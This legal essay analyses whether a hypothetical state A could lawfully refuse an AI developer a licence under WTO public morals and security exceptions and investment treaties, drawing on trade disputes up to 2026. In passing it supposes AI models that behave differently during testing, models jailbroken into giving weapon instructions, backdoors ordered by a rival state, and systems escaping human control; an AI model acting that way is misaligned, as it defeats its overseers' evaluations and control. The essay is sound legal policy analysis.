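A panel report of 30 January 2026, in *US – Certain Tax Credits under the Inflation Reduction Act*, shows how a defence can fail at the first step. The act gives tax credits to clean energy projects, with a bonus for those that use American materials. To earn the bonus, a project must use structural steel and iron made entirely in the United States and a minimum share of American manufactured components, which started at 40% and rises to 55%. China complained that the bonus discriminated against its goods. The United States did not deny the breach and relied entirely on the public morals exception in the goods agreement, which closely resembles the one in the GATS but does not mention public order.

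The United States invoked moral norms against unfair competition, coercion, forced labour and theft, and argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy by violating them. It said the bonus would protect American morals by reducing reliance on China. USTR argued that the exception did not require the imported goods themselves to be morally offensive.

The panel accepted that the norms against forced labour and theft were public morals, which China did not dispute, but rejected the other two norms. Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* explains that the conduct the United States complained of went well beyond what American competition law prohibits, and that the United States never defined the scope of its norm against coercion. China also produced evidence that the United States used subsidies and executive orders to seek dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI. Naidu's *Into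 the Void* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that this evidence "cast doubt" on a broad American moral norm against non-market conduct.

The accepted norms did not justify the bonus, because the panel found that Congress had not designed it to protect them. The act and its regulations do not mention morals. Officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, had promoted the bonus as a way to strengthen manufacturing, supply chains and energy security. Zhou reports that the panel did not regard concerns labelled economic or security as moral ones. The structure of the credits also contradicted the claim that the bonus protected morals. A project built with Chinese steel still received the basic credit, and one with up to 45% Chinese components could receive the bonus if it met the steel rule. That rule excluded steel from American allies, whom nobody had accused of forced labour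 or theft, on the same terms as Chinese steel.

Galbraith and Wu (2026) point out in *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* that the panel stopped there and never considered necessity or the chapeau. The panel also applied a demanding version of the first step by examining what the measure was actually for. In a 2016 dispute about Colombian tariffs, the Appellate Body had asked little more than whether the measure was incapable of protecting public morals. Because the United States appealed, the 2026 panel's report is not binding, and A could still argue for the easier test.

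The ruling weakens part of the argument in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, which predicted that national security concerns would count as public morals. But A has better options than the United States had. The GATS lists public order as well as morals, and A could also rely on the protection of life and health. According to Naidu, Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute thought that even the American credits would have been easier to defend on grounds of health or conservation. A licence refusal is also a prohibition, whereas the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* gives the choice of financial incentives over an outright ban as one reason the panel doubted the credits' moral purpose.

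### What A would have to prove about N

A panel would begin with A's licensing law and what officials said when they adopted it. If ministers had promised to create national AI champions, N's home state would quote them. Statements A made only after the dispute began would carry little weight. The panel would also consider A's other conduct. If A refused N a licence on safety grounds while its own ministries kept using N's models, the panel might doubt the safety purpose, much as an earlier panel doubted a moral objection to steel that still qualified for a tax credit.

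A would then need evidence of danger. The most useful would be results from its own tests, run before the refusal, showing for example that N's model gives working instructions for a weapon once a user gets round its safeguards. Records of serious misuse, or of weaknesses that would let a thief copy the weights, would also count. General research on the dangers of advanced AI supports having a licence but is weak evidence about N. A could have the same problem the United States had with organised crime, where the harm was plausible but the evidence did not tie it to the suppliers in question.

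If A refuses N because N's home state has not joined the AI agreement, A would have to show that developers from non-parties are more dangerous, or at least that A cannot find out how dangerous they are. In the gambling case, the Appellate Body did not require proof that Antiguan bookmakers in particular were dangerous, because the American laws applied to remote gambling from anywhere.

### Testing, audits and conditional approval

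N's home state would be wise to propose specific alternatives, since Antigua lost on necessity after failing to do so. The most obvious alternative is for A to test N's model. A could reply that tests miss some dangers and that a model may behave differently during testing. This reply works only if A does not trust the same tests for other developers. In the Korea–Beef dispute, the Appellate Body suggested that a milder measure may well be reasonably available if the state already uses it for similar conduct elsewhere. If A licensed P based on a test, it will struggle to explain why it couldn't give N the same test.

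N might also offer to pay for independent audits. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021), a chapter about data rules, predicts that panels will treat private certification as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it, partly because governments may doubt how reliable private standards are. The chapter adds that certification would be more credible if companies and regulators developed it together. An audit that A's regulator designed, with access to N's data centre, would therefore be a much better alternative than a certificate from a firm N chose.

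A third possibility is conditional approval. A could license N to serve only identified customers, require it to keep records and report incidents, or withhold approval for its most capable model. In the 2001 asbestos case, Canada argued that France could have allowed controlled use of asbestos instead of banning it. The Appellate Body disagreed, because France had chosen to halt the risk and controlled use would have let some of it continue. A could make the same argument about a model that might help cause mass deaths. For a model whose main danger is fraud, conditions would probably be enough, and a complete refusal would be hard to justify.

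If A refused N a licence only because it had already issued five, it would have to show that it could not supervise a sixth developer. N's home state would propose charging developers a fee and hiring more inspectors. A shortage of qualified inspectors might be a real technical difficulty, but A would need to show that it had tried to recruit them.

### Licences for comparable firms

Suppose A has licensed a domestic developer whose model is as capable as N's and did no better in the tests. A could no longer argue that it had to refuse N to keep such models off the market, because one is already on sale. The licence would also look like arbitrary discrimination under the chapeau. The American gambling laws failed on the same ground because of an apparent exemption for one kind of bet, and a licence for a close domestic competitor would be a much bigger exception.

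A might rely on the Appellate Body's warning against drawing conclusions from a few cases. That warning concerned decisions not to prosecute, which a government can make for many reasons and may never explain. A licensing authority must decide each application and normally keeps a file. N's home state could ask the panel to compare the two files. If the domestic developer had better security or had agreed to restrictions that N rejected, A could justify the difference. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* gives the opposite situation as an example of a likely breach: a state deliberately refuses licences to foreign suppliers over their algorithms, whatever the quality of those algorithms.

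P's licence causes a similar problem, and A cannot solve it just by citing the AI agreement. Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres because waste tyres catch fire and collect water where mosquitoes breed. It exempted its partners in the Mercosur trade bloc after a Mercosur tribunal ruled against the ban. The Appellate Body held in 2007 that this discrimination was unjustifiable because the reason for it had nothing to do with health. A treaty obligation to admit developers from parties would not by itself show that N is more dangerous than P.

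The United States made a mistake closer to A's in a 1998 dispute about shrimp fishing that killed sea turtles. It excluded shrimp from countries it had not certified, even when a boat had used the same turtle-safe methods as American boats. The Appellate Body found this unjustifiable. It also objected that the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others. A's refusal to consider N's own safety record because of where N comes from is open to the same criticism. A might rely on the words "where like conditions prevail" in response. If N's home state does not inspect its developers and will not let A do so, conditions there may be different, at least for models that N runs from abroad.

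### How an international agreement can help

*Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging* shows how a treaty can strengthen a claim of necessity. In 2012, Australia banned logos and brand colours from cigarette packs. Four countries that export tobacco products challenged the ban under the WTO's intellectual property agreement and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which prohibits product regulations that restrict trade more than necessary. The case did not involve Article XIV of the GATS, but the test of necessity is similar.

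The complainants proposed higher taxes, a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, public information campaigns and official approval of each pack design. Australia already used several of these measures and argued that plain packs worked alongside them. The panel upheld the ban in 2018. The Appellate Body confirmed the result in 2020 but did not adopt all of the panel's reasoning.

Australia was a party to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, whose guidelines recommend that parties consider plain packaging. The panel did not treat these guidelines as an international standard that would have created a presumption in Australia's favour. But in considering whether the ban unjustifiably burdened trademarks, it took into account that Australia had acted in line with emerging international health policy. The Appellate Body described this as additional factual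 support. The convention was therefore evidence that the policy was reasonable, even though two of the complainants, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic, had never joined it.

An AI agreement could help A against N's home state in the same way. It would need to identify the dangers, explain the scientific basis for concern and recommend licensing as a response. Its value as evidence would depend on how many states had joined and how independent its experts were. The tobacco convention has more than 180 parties, and an agreement among a few states with leading AI companies would be much less persuasive. The comparison is also limited in N's case because Australia's rule applied to every brand, whatever its origin. A clause recommending the exclusion of firms from non-parties would be evidence of what the parties had agreed, not of any danger from those firms.

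### Catastrophes that have not happened

A government worried about an AI catastrophe may find these steps too demanding, since it has no past disasters from which to calculate a probability. The precautionary principle would let it act before the proof is complete. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health lets members take provisional measures while the science is incomplete, but the GATS has no equivalent rule.

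WTO case law is more accommodating than this objection suggests. In the asbestos case, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists and choose its own level of protection. In the Brazilian case, it accepted that a measure's contribution might take years to appear, and that a government could demonstrate it by sound reasoning from tested hypotheses, without measuring the result. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* argues that panels, which have limited technical expertise, should not redo a government's assessment from scratch. A could therefore defend itself with expert evaluations showing that a model has a dangerous ability, even if nobody has yet used that ability to cause harm.

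The steps are harder to satisfy when no test can detect the danger. If A feared that a future system might escape human control but could not say which features of N's models made this more likely, it would have little evidence that refusing N reduced the risk. The asbestos and Brazilian cases are imperfect precedents, because the health effects of asbestos were well established and nobody doubted that mosquitoes spread disease.

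A could find it difficult to prove that refusing N a licence contributes to safety, even if the danger is real. The refusal stops N from selling in A, but N can go on training models at home, and a catastrophe that began there might still reach A. A could argue that its refusal, combined with refusals by other parties, would reduce N's revenue and put pressure on its home state. The Appellate Body has accepted that a measure may contribute to its objective as part of a wider policy. But this argument would present the refusal as a way of influencing another government, making it harder for A to claim that it refused the licence because of N's own conduct.

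The requirement of even-handed treatment is much easier to reconcile with uncertainty. A government that doesn't know how dangerous advanced models are can refuse to license any of them, including those of its own developers. That rule might still breach market access commitments because it amounts to a quota of zero, but the government could defend it as a precaution. It could not use that defence for a rule that blocked N but allowed the sale of a domestic model whose dangers were equally uncertain.

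## The WTO security exception and who decides when it applies

If A cannot show that N's models are dangerous, or has licensed a domestic firm whose models are no safer, the general exceptions will probably not excuse its refusal. A may then turn to the security exception in Article XIV bis of the GATS, which has no rule against arbitrary discrimination and largely leaves each state to judge what its security requires. *Security exceptions under the GATS* (Hrynkiv and Delimatsis, 2020) describes the article as a broad carve-out because it overrides every duty in the treaty. A could use it against the market access, national treatment and MFN claims, but only in the situations the article lists.

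### The text, clause by clause

The GATS security exception closely follows Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947. The table compares the two articles, which *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints side by side.

| GATS Article XIV bis | What it provides | Difference from GATT Article XXI |
|---|---|---|
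| 1(a) | A state may withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests | None |
| 1(b)(i) | A state may act on services supplied, directly or indirectly, to provision a military establishment | The GATT clause covers traffic in arms, and in other goods that supply a military establishment |
| 1(b)(ii) | A state may act on fissionable and fusionable materials and their source materials | The GATT clause mentions only fissionable materials |
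| 1(b)(iii) | A state may act in time of war or other emergency in international relations | None |
| 1(c) | A state may carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security | None |
| 2 | A state must inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services when it uses 1(b) or 1(c), and when it stops | The GATT article has no such paragraph |

Clause 1(a) contains the words "it considers", which leave judgment to the state, so A could refuse to show a panel its intelligence reports about N. The same words appear at the start of clause 1(b), which protects any action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The grammar allows three readings. On the narrowest, the state judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also judges what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also judges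 whether a war or emergency exists, which leaves a panel nothing to review.

A panel could decide for itself whether the UN Charter required a state to act, because clause 1(c) does not contain the words "it considers". An AI agreement would not be part of the Charter, but a binding decision of the UN Security Council could create a duty under the Charter.

The missing reference to arms matters for AI because the GATT lets a state restrict trade in weapons whoever buys them, while the GATS has no equivalent for services that work like weapons. For example, N might sell companies a model that finds flaws in their software, which criminals could also use to break into computer networks. The military clause would not cover that service unless it also provisions a military.

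The duty to inform the Council is weak, because it applies only "to the fullest extent possible" and the text includes no rule that a state loses the exception by ignoring it. A would still be wise to comply, because a notice filed when it refused N's licence would be evidence that security was the real reason rather than one its lawyers found later.

No panel appears to have interpreted Article XIV bis. The rulings so far concern the GATT clause and an almost identical one in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. The analogy is closest for an emergency in international relations, because the wording there is identical.

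### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

Ukraine brought the first case that led to a ruling. After its government changed in February 2014, Ukraine chose economic integration with the European Union over a Russian-led union, and its relations with Russia collapsed. From January 2016, Russia required road and rail cargo from Ukraine to Kazakhstan to detour through Belarus and to carry seals and registration cards for inspection at set control points. It also banned the transit of some goods.

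Russia did not try to show that these restrictions complied with the ordinary trade rules. It argued that it alone could judge its security, and that the panel therefore had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party in the case, accepted jurisdiction but said there were no legal criteria by which the panel could decide the matter.

In April 2019, the panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* rejected both arguments. It accepted that the grammar allowed the widest reading of "it considers", but reasoned that the three situations in clause (b) exist to limit a state's discretion, which they could not do if each state decided for itself whether they applied. The panel held that whether a war or other emergency exists, and whether the state acted during it, are questions of fact.

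The panel defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability engulfing or surrounding a state. Political or economic differences are not enough unless they give rise to military interests or interests in law and public order.

The panel gave states much more latitude over what they may do in an emergency. Essential security interests concern the basic functions of a state, such as protecting its territory and people from external threats and keeping order at home. Each state generally decides what these interests are, provided it acts in good faith and does not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. The panel then asked whether the measure was so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly believe it protected those interests. If the measure is not that remote, the state alone decides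 whether it is necessary.

Russia won despite saying very little about the emergency, which it described mainly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, loss of control over the border, refugees and sanctions. The panel could draw on other evidence, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. The restrictions were plausibly connected to the emergency because they concerned the border between the two countries. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. Of the reports on the security exception discussed here, it is the only one that has been adopted.

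At the meeting that adopted the panel's report, the United States complained that the panel had made Russia's case on Russia's behalf. This is a fair criticism of how the panel handled the evidence, but it does not show that the panel misread the exception. If A refused N a licence, it could not count on the same help, because the UN has recognised no armed conflict over AI that a panel could use to fill the gaps in A's explanation.

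### A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia

On 5 June 2017, Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, accusing it of supporting terrorism, which Qatar denied. Soon afterwards, a broadcaster called beoutQ began to pirate the sports programmes of beIN, a Doha-based company. Saudi measures against showing sympathy for Qatar effectively prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers to sue, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute beoutQ. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement.

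The panel in *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) turned the reasoning of *Russia – Traffic in Transit* into four steps. It asked whether there was a war or other emergency, whether the state had acted during it, whether the state had explained its security interests well enough for a panel to assess the link between them and its actions, and whether that link was plausible.

The emergency was harder to establish than in the Russian case because there was no armed conflict. Saudi Arabia said that severing relations was the "ultimate State expression" of an emergency. Japan, a third party, objected that this was circular, because a state could then create an emergency by its own decision. The panel held that the complete break in relations, similar action by other countries, and repeated accusations of terrorism together amounted to heightened tension or crisis, despite some continuing cooperation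 in international bodies.

Saudi Arabia had explained its interests only as protection from "terrorism and extremism", and the panel accepted this. It found that the exception covered denying beIN access to lawyers, which was a plausible part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. But the exception did not cover the refusal to prosecute beoutQ. The Saudi authorities could have charged a pirate without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries, including European football bodies that had sent evidence.

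WTO members never adopted the report. Saudi Arabia appealed to the Appellate Body, which could not sit, and Qatar ended the dispute in April 2022 after the two countries resumed relations. The ruling is still a useful warning to A that, even in a genuine emergency, each measure needs its own connection to the danger. If A barred N during a crisis but let other AI developers from the same country keep selling similar models, A would struggle to explain that connection.

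### American tariffs and Hong Kong labels

In December 2022, WTO panels rejected American security defences in two sets of disputes. The first concerned additional tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. The panel on China's complaint found that the tariffs exceeded American commitments, and that exemptions for countries such as Australia, Brazil and South Korea breached the MFN duty (WTO, 2022). Parallel reports dealt with complaints from Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

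The evidence included statements by the G7 and the chair of an OECD ministerial meeting about excess capacity in the world steel industry, but the panel did not find that the situation amounted to an emergency in international relations. Kobayashi (小林) writes in *米国－通商拡大法 232条鉄鋼・アルミ措置*, a Japanese commentary on the case, that the panel required a situation at least comparable to war in gravity. Kobayashi adds that the panel did not expressly rely on the Russian and Saudi rulings but interpreted the exception in a similar way. The rulings are more persuasive as a group because this panel reached much the same conclusion about review by its own reasoning.

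The other dispute began after the United States decided in July 2020 that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough from mainland China to justify separate treatment. American customs then required importers to label goods made in Hong Kong as coming from "China". Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained. The panel held that the words "it considers" do not extend to the listed situations, that the labelling rule was discriminatory, and that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency (WTO, 2022).

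The panel accepted that the United States and other members were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong. But in a passage quoted by the South China Morning Post, it found that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity". The panel had compared the situation with those in earlier cases, and in the full WTO report it rejected an American suggestion that this amounted to requiring a parallel with the Russian case. A new kind of emergency could therefore qualify in principle, if it is grave enough.

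The United States appealed both sets of rulings, so members have not adopted them. Its notice of appeal in Norway's case, United States (2023), cited Article XIV bis of the GATS, which covers services, alongside the GATT clause, although the dispute was about metal. The law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* explains that the appeal put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely. Semafor reported that a spokesman for the US Trade Representative said the government would not remove the Hong Kong labelling rule.

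### How much a state must explain

The WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* held that a state must explain its security interests more specifically the further an emergency is from armed conflict or a breakdown of law and order. It found Russia's vague account "minimally satisfactory" only because the situation was so close to war.

Suppose N's home state has attacked A. A could probably justify refusing N a licence by saying that it will not let an enemy's company run systems in its territory. If the two states have merely broken off relations after a series of cyberattacks, A should say more, for example by explaining that N's home state can compel N to hand over customers' data and by identifying the public services that use N's models.

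The Saudi panel applied this idea loosely. Qatar argued that the dispute was far from war and that Saudi Arabia had stated its interests too abstractly. The panel replied that the requirement was "not particularly onerous" and that a state needed to say only enough for the panel to test the link between the measure and the interest. A future panel could therefore accept a fairly general statement about hostile control of AI systems.

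The sliding requirement does not relax the definition of an emergency. The American defence failed in the steel and Hong Kong disputes because the panels found no emergency, so a more detailed account of the security interests could not have changed the outcome. Likewise, A might write a thorough report on the dangers of foreign AI and still lose if its relations with N's home state were normal.

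### The American case against review

*Third Party Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2019) gives the fullest version of the American argument about the GATS clause. USTR wrote it for a dispute between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates that ended without a ruling. The argument starts with the words "it considers" but also relies on the surrounding text. The general exceptions use "necessary" without "it considers", and they prohibit arbitrary discrimination, a prohibition that the security exception omits. The security exception's clause on United Nations Charter obligations also lacks "it considers", which suggests that the drafters chose carefully where to leave the judgment to the state. The French and Spanish versions of the GATT clause use verb forms that, according to USTR, express a belief rather than an objective fact.

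These points strongly support letting the state decide what is necessary, as the Russian panel also did. They give weaker support for letting it decide whether an emergency exists. USTR says that the listed situations "guide" a state's use of its rights, but they would hardly limit those rights if nobody could enforce them.

USTR has a better point about evidence. A state may withhold information it considers sensitive, so a panel may have to judge an emergency without seeing the most important facts. Russia relied on this difficulty when it answered with hypothetical circumstances. But the difficulty is no reason for the panel to decide nothing, because public facts will normally reveal a war or a complete break in relations. The problem is more serious for AI, where the best evidence might be a secret finding that a foreign government had tampered with a model.

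The American argument also relies on an early GATT dispute in which Czechoslovakia complained about American export controls. The members found, with only Czechoslovakia dissenting, that the United States had not failed to carry out its obligations. USTR treats this decision as an agreement that each state judges its own security. But members could have rejected the complaint because they thought the controls were justified, so the vote does not settle who should decide. The panel in the Russian case surveyed later practice and found no common understanding of the exception.

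### What the drafters intended

Both sides find support in the negotiations of 1946 to 1948, when governments drafted the GATT together with a charter for an International Trade Organization that was never established. USTR quotes an informal summary from November 1947, which says that members could do "whatever they think necessary" to protect their security in the circumstances the clause describes. Earlier that year, Australia had dropped an objection to the exception after being assured that a country harmed by a security measure could bring a non-violation complaint. In 1948, a working party said that such a measure would be consistent with the charter but might still deprive other members of benefits, and that those members should be able to complain on that basis.

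The panel in the Russian case drew the opposite conclusion, partly from what the American negotiators had said. Some members of the delegation wanted a wide exception to protect American freedom of action, while others feared that foreign governments would abuse it. One delegate thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to include a clause that offered an easy escape from it. Those who wanted limits won a vote, and the American proposal of 4 July 1947 reflected their position by letting the state judge whether its measure was necessary but not whether the other elements of the exception were met.

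Later that month, a Dutch delegate asked what the clause meant. The American delegate replied that an exception for any measure relating to security interests "would permit anything under the sun". The drafters wanted to allow genuine security measures but stop countries from using security as a cover for commercial ones. The American delegate gave an example of an emergency: the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when there had been fighting in Europe for two years.

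This history favours limited review. The promise to Australia shows that a non-violation complaint was available, but not that it was the only remedy. The words "whatever they think necessary" are about necessity too, and the summary tied them to the listed circumstances. Nobody in 1947 was thinking about a private company whose product could endanger several countries at once, but the delegate's example suggests that an emergency meant a conflict between states that was already under way, at least elsewhere.

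### The proposals of 2024 and 2026

After losing on this point before the panels, the United States tried to change the law by agreement. In a January 2023 statement reproduced in *National Security Disputes, Non-Violation Nullification or Impairment, and Authoritative Interpretations* (2023), it said that the panels had been wrong to rule on national security and that affected members should use non-violation complaints instead.

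The Biden administration developed this into a formal paper in December 2024, which *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024) quotes at length. Under the administration's draft interpretation, each member determines for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. A panel "shall not review" a member's use of the exception and may only note it. The draft expressly covers Article XIV bis of the GATS.

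The paper offered the affected country something in return, under four guidelines:

- The complaining state would not challenge the use of the security exception.
- The state that took the measure would not contest the non-violation claim, as long as the complainant had not already retaliated.
- Arbitrators would calculate the value of the lost trade benefits.
- The complainant could then suspend tariff concessions of equal value.

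Under this bargain, A could exclude N immediately, and A's exporters might face higher tariffs in N's home state. That would be a substantial improvement on an ordinary non-violation complaint, which is hard to win and has a weaker remedy. The bargain would work less well for services, because the GATS allows non-violation complaints only about benefits that a state could reasonably have expected from a commitment in another member's Schedule. If A had never opened the relevant sector, N's home state could not use such a complaint to replace its MFN claim, unless the bargain also changed that rule.

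In its March 2026 paper, the United States repeated the substance of the draft interpretation but left out the four guidelines, and IELP Blog asked whether the guidelines were still under consideration.

The 2026 paper also argues that many bilateral and regional trade agreements leave security decisions to governments. Some do, but their wording weakens the American reading of the WTO text. Article 32.2 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada protects measures that a party "considers necessary" for its essential security, without listing the situations in which the exception applies. The GATS has such a list, which its negotiators could have left out if they had wanted to give states complete discretion.

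Members can adopt an authoritative interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they may not use one to bypass the rules on amending the treaty. Opponents could argue that removing review from the exception is an amendment. The ministerial conference held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 does not appear to have adopted the American text. A panel hearing A's defence today would therefore be free to follow the earlier rulings. If it did, A could do as the United States has done and appeal to the Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases.

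### Refusing N because of military use

A could first argue that N's models help armies plan operations or analyse intelligence. The GATS clause covers services supplied "directly or indirectly" to provision a military establishment, without specifying whose. A could use it to stop N from using the data centre in A to run systems for the army of N's home state. A sale to a defence contractor should also be covered, as indirect supply.

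A does not need the security exception to keep N out of its army's contracts, because under Article XIII of the GATS the market access, national treatment and MFN duties do not apply to services that government agencies buy for governmental purposes.

A developer licence covers N's whole business in A, but the clause concerns services supplied for a military purpose. A translation service for hospitals does not have a military purpose merely because soldiers could use the same model. The panel in the Russian case thought that the words "relating to" require a close and genuine relationship between the measure and its objective, which a panel can assess for itself. If N earned a tenth of its revenue in A from defence contractors, A could more easily justify a licence condition barring those sales than a refusal that also ended the rest of N's business there.

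A would answer that it cannot tell who is using each account, so only a complete ban prevents military use. This argument would be stronger if N had already supplied a hostile army through civilian customers. Without such evidence, a panel would probably see the refusal as a general restriction on a technology with military uses, which is broader than the exception's text covers.

A might also rely on the nuclear clause if a model gave useful help with enriching uranium. A refusal based on that result would at least concern materials the clause covers. The clause would not justify excluding every advanced model, and it would not cover a refusal aimed at preventing biological weapons, which the article does not mention.

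### Rivalry with N's home state

A's second possible ground is that N's home state is a rival that could order N to spy on customers, build a backdoor into its models, or switch them off in a crisis. These are ordinary security concerns, and A would have wide discretion in defining them. But unless the military or nuclear clause applies, A must show that it acted during a war or other emergency in international relations.

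Competition for leadership in AI, a quarrel over tariffs, or the home state's refusal to join the AI agreement would not meet that condition. The Russian panel expected WTO members to have political and economic conflicts from time to time. Armed conflict between the two states would clearly meet it, and excluding N would be plausibly connected to that conflict.

The hard cases lie between these two. Suppose hackers working for N's home state have attacked A's hospitals, and both governments have recalled their ambassadors. A would cite the phrase "heightened tension or crisis" from the Russian ruling, which WTO members adopted. N's home state would cite the steel report, which compares the severity of such a crisis to that of war. The Saudi ruling helps A if A has also closed the border and ended other trade, because steps that also hurt A show that it regards the crisis as serious. If A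 has refused one AI company a licence and changed nothing else, a panel is more likely to suspect a commercial motive.

The scope of A's rule could also weaken A's case. If A refuses every developer from a non-party, it excludes firms from friendly countries as well as N, and an emergency with one state can't explain excluding the others. A rule limited to developers controlled by a hostile state would fit the exception better. A would also need to end the rule when the emergency ended, or N's home state might argue that A was no longer acting "in time of" an emergency.

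If A had refused N before relations broke down, the exception would not excuse that refusal for the period before the emergency began, though A could make a new decision during the emergency.

### A general danger from advanced AI

The third ground for refusing N is that advanced AI is dangerous whoever develops it. A model might escape human control or help a small group make a biological weapon. States might conclude an AI agreement mainly to prevent such disasters, but this ground fits the text of Article XIV bis worst.

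Protecting the population is an essential security interest on almost any view, but a panel would still have to place the danger in one of the situations the exception lists. A civilian model that might cause an accident does not supply an army, concern nuclear materials or, in itself, create a war.

That leaves an "emergency in international relations". A could point out that the panel in the Russian case included general instability engulfing a state in its definition, and that an AI disaster might cause such instability. But the panel understood international relations as political interaction, primarily between states, and a badly designed model can threaten two countries whose relations are excellent. If N's home state offered to cooperate on inspections, A would struggle to describe its relationship with that state as an emergency.

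Timing is an even greater obstacle. The exception applies to action taken during an emergency, but licensing is supposed to prevent a catastrophe, so A would refuse N a licence before anything had happened, under a rule it intended to keep for years. A could invoke the exception more credibly once a model had caused mass deaths or governments had begun to threaten each other over it, but by then licensing would have failed.

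The steel dispute is the closest comparison. The panel found no emergency in international relations, even though excess capacity was a persistent worldwide problem that several governments had called serious. If the parties to an AI agreement declared that advanced AI threatens humanity, their declaration would be stronger evidence of danger than the steel statements, which were about an economic problem. But the declaration alone would not show that relations between states had reached the necessary level of crisis.

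A could reply that an interpretation from 2019 should not prevent governments from dealing with a technology that changes every few months. "Emergency" is a generic term, like those in the Chinese music case, so a panel might accept that an uncontrolled AI system spreading across borders was a new example of one. Treating the mere existence of advanced models as a permanent emergency would stretch the term much further and would allow almost any government to close its AI market indefinitely.

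A would therefore do better to defend a general safety rule under the exception for life and health, despite its stricter tests, unless the danger had become part of a grave crisis between states.

Some regional agreements have wording that suits AI better. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose members include China, Japan and Australia, allows action to protect critical public infrastructure such as communications, power and water, whether publicly or privately owned. This would cover action against a model that could disable a power grid, even in peacetime. The agreement also mentions a "national emergency", which need not involve another country. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union extends its military clause to technology and to supplies for "other security" establishments, but it still requires a war or an international emergency.

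If A and N's home state both belonged to the Asian agreement, A could rely on that agreement's wider clause in a dispute under it. But N's home state could avoid the clause by bringing its complaint at the WTO under the GATS.

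## Investment claims by developers refused or stripped of a licence

Even if A defeated every claim at the WTO, N could still sue A under the BIT. The arbitrators would apply the BIT's terms, and A could use exceptions like those in the GATS only if the BIT contained them. But N would first have to show that the BIT protects it.

### Customers, subsidiaries and data centres

Having customers in a country probably does not give a developer an investment there. In *Apotex v. United States*, a Canadian company had prepared applications to sell its medicines in the United States. The tribunal found that it had no American investment because it made the medicines in Canada and exported them. A developer that runs its models in its home country and sells access over the internet is in much the same position. Kryvoi suggests that local users and revenue might connect such a business to the host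 state, but accepts that a tribunal may treat a firm with no local presence as a trader rather than an investor. A tribunal seems more likely to treat it as a trader, since every exporter has foreign customers and revenue.

A modest local presence can change the result. In *SGS v. Philippines*, a Swiss inspection company did most of its work outside the Philippines, but the tribunal thought a liaison office with several employees was enough of a connection. N's subsidiary and data centre are a much stronger connection. It is less clear whether N could also claim for the online sales it made from abroad. Tribunals often treat connected assets and contracts as a single investment, so N would argue that its local and online businesses depended on each other. A would reply that N could have sold online without building the data centre.

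A licence may itself be an investment. The treaty between the United States and Rwanda lists licences, authorisations and permits among the assets it protects, though American treaties of this type usually exclude permits that create no rights under domestic law. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, considers it arguable that a company has made an investment when it obtains a licence to operate an AI platform or installs servers in the host country. Servers are the safer basis for a claim, because a licence that the regulator may withdraw at will gives its holder few rights.

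N must also have invested lawfully. The Chinese investor Fengzhen Min set up a company in South Korea in 2007, which borrowed 380 billion won from a bank for an office project in Beijing. When the company failed to repay, the bank sold the shares it held as collateral, and Min brought a treaty claim against Korea. The tribunal found in 2024 that Min had set up the company and acquired its shares as part of an illegal scheme to obtain the loans. In September 2026, a review committee refused to annul that award, according to The Korea Times' *Korea prevails in $196 mil. investor-state dispute against Chinese investor* (2026). N does not face this problem if it built its data centre before A required a licence. If it built the centre afterwards and sold its services without permission, A would argue that the investment was illegal from the start. Tribunals have tended to forgive small administrative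 errors, but operating without the one permit the law requires is a serious breach.

### Refusal at the border and revocation

A newcomer that has spent money only on its application may have no investment to protect. In *Mihaly v. Sri Lanka*, an American company spent years preparing a power project but never got a final contract, and a tribunal held in 2002 that its preparatory spending was not an investment. An AI developer could similarly spend millions on safety tests for A's regulator and have no claim if it is refused a licence.

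Treaties that extend national treatment and MFN to the entry stage partly fill this gap. Eftekhar gives Articles 14.4 and 14.5 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement as examples. However, the agreement's annex on investor arbitration, which covers only the United States and Mexico, generally excludes discrimination claims about establishing or acquiring an investment. A Mexican developer that the United States refused to admit would therefore have a treaty right but would normally need the Mexican government to enforce it. Any firm relying on an entry right would need to check whether the arbitration clause covers it.

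A revocation is easier to challenge than a refusal. A state that grants a licence has accepted that the developer meets its conditions, so it must explain what changed if it revokes the licence. The developer has probably spent money in reliance on the licence, and its accounts show what the business earned. But it can claim only the rights that the licence gave it. The American company Neustar ran Colombia's ".co" internet domain under a ten-year concession, and argued that it had met the conditions for another ten years. Colombia declined to renew the concession and held a public tender. Kryvoi reports that the arbitration ended in Colombia's favour.

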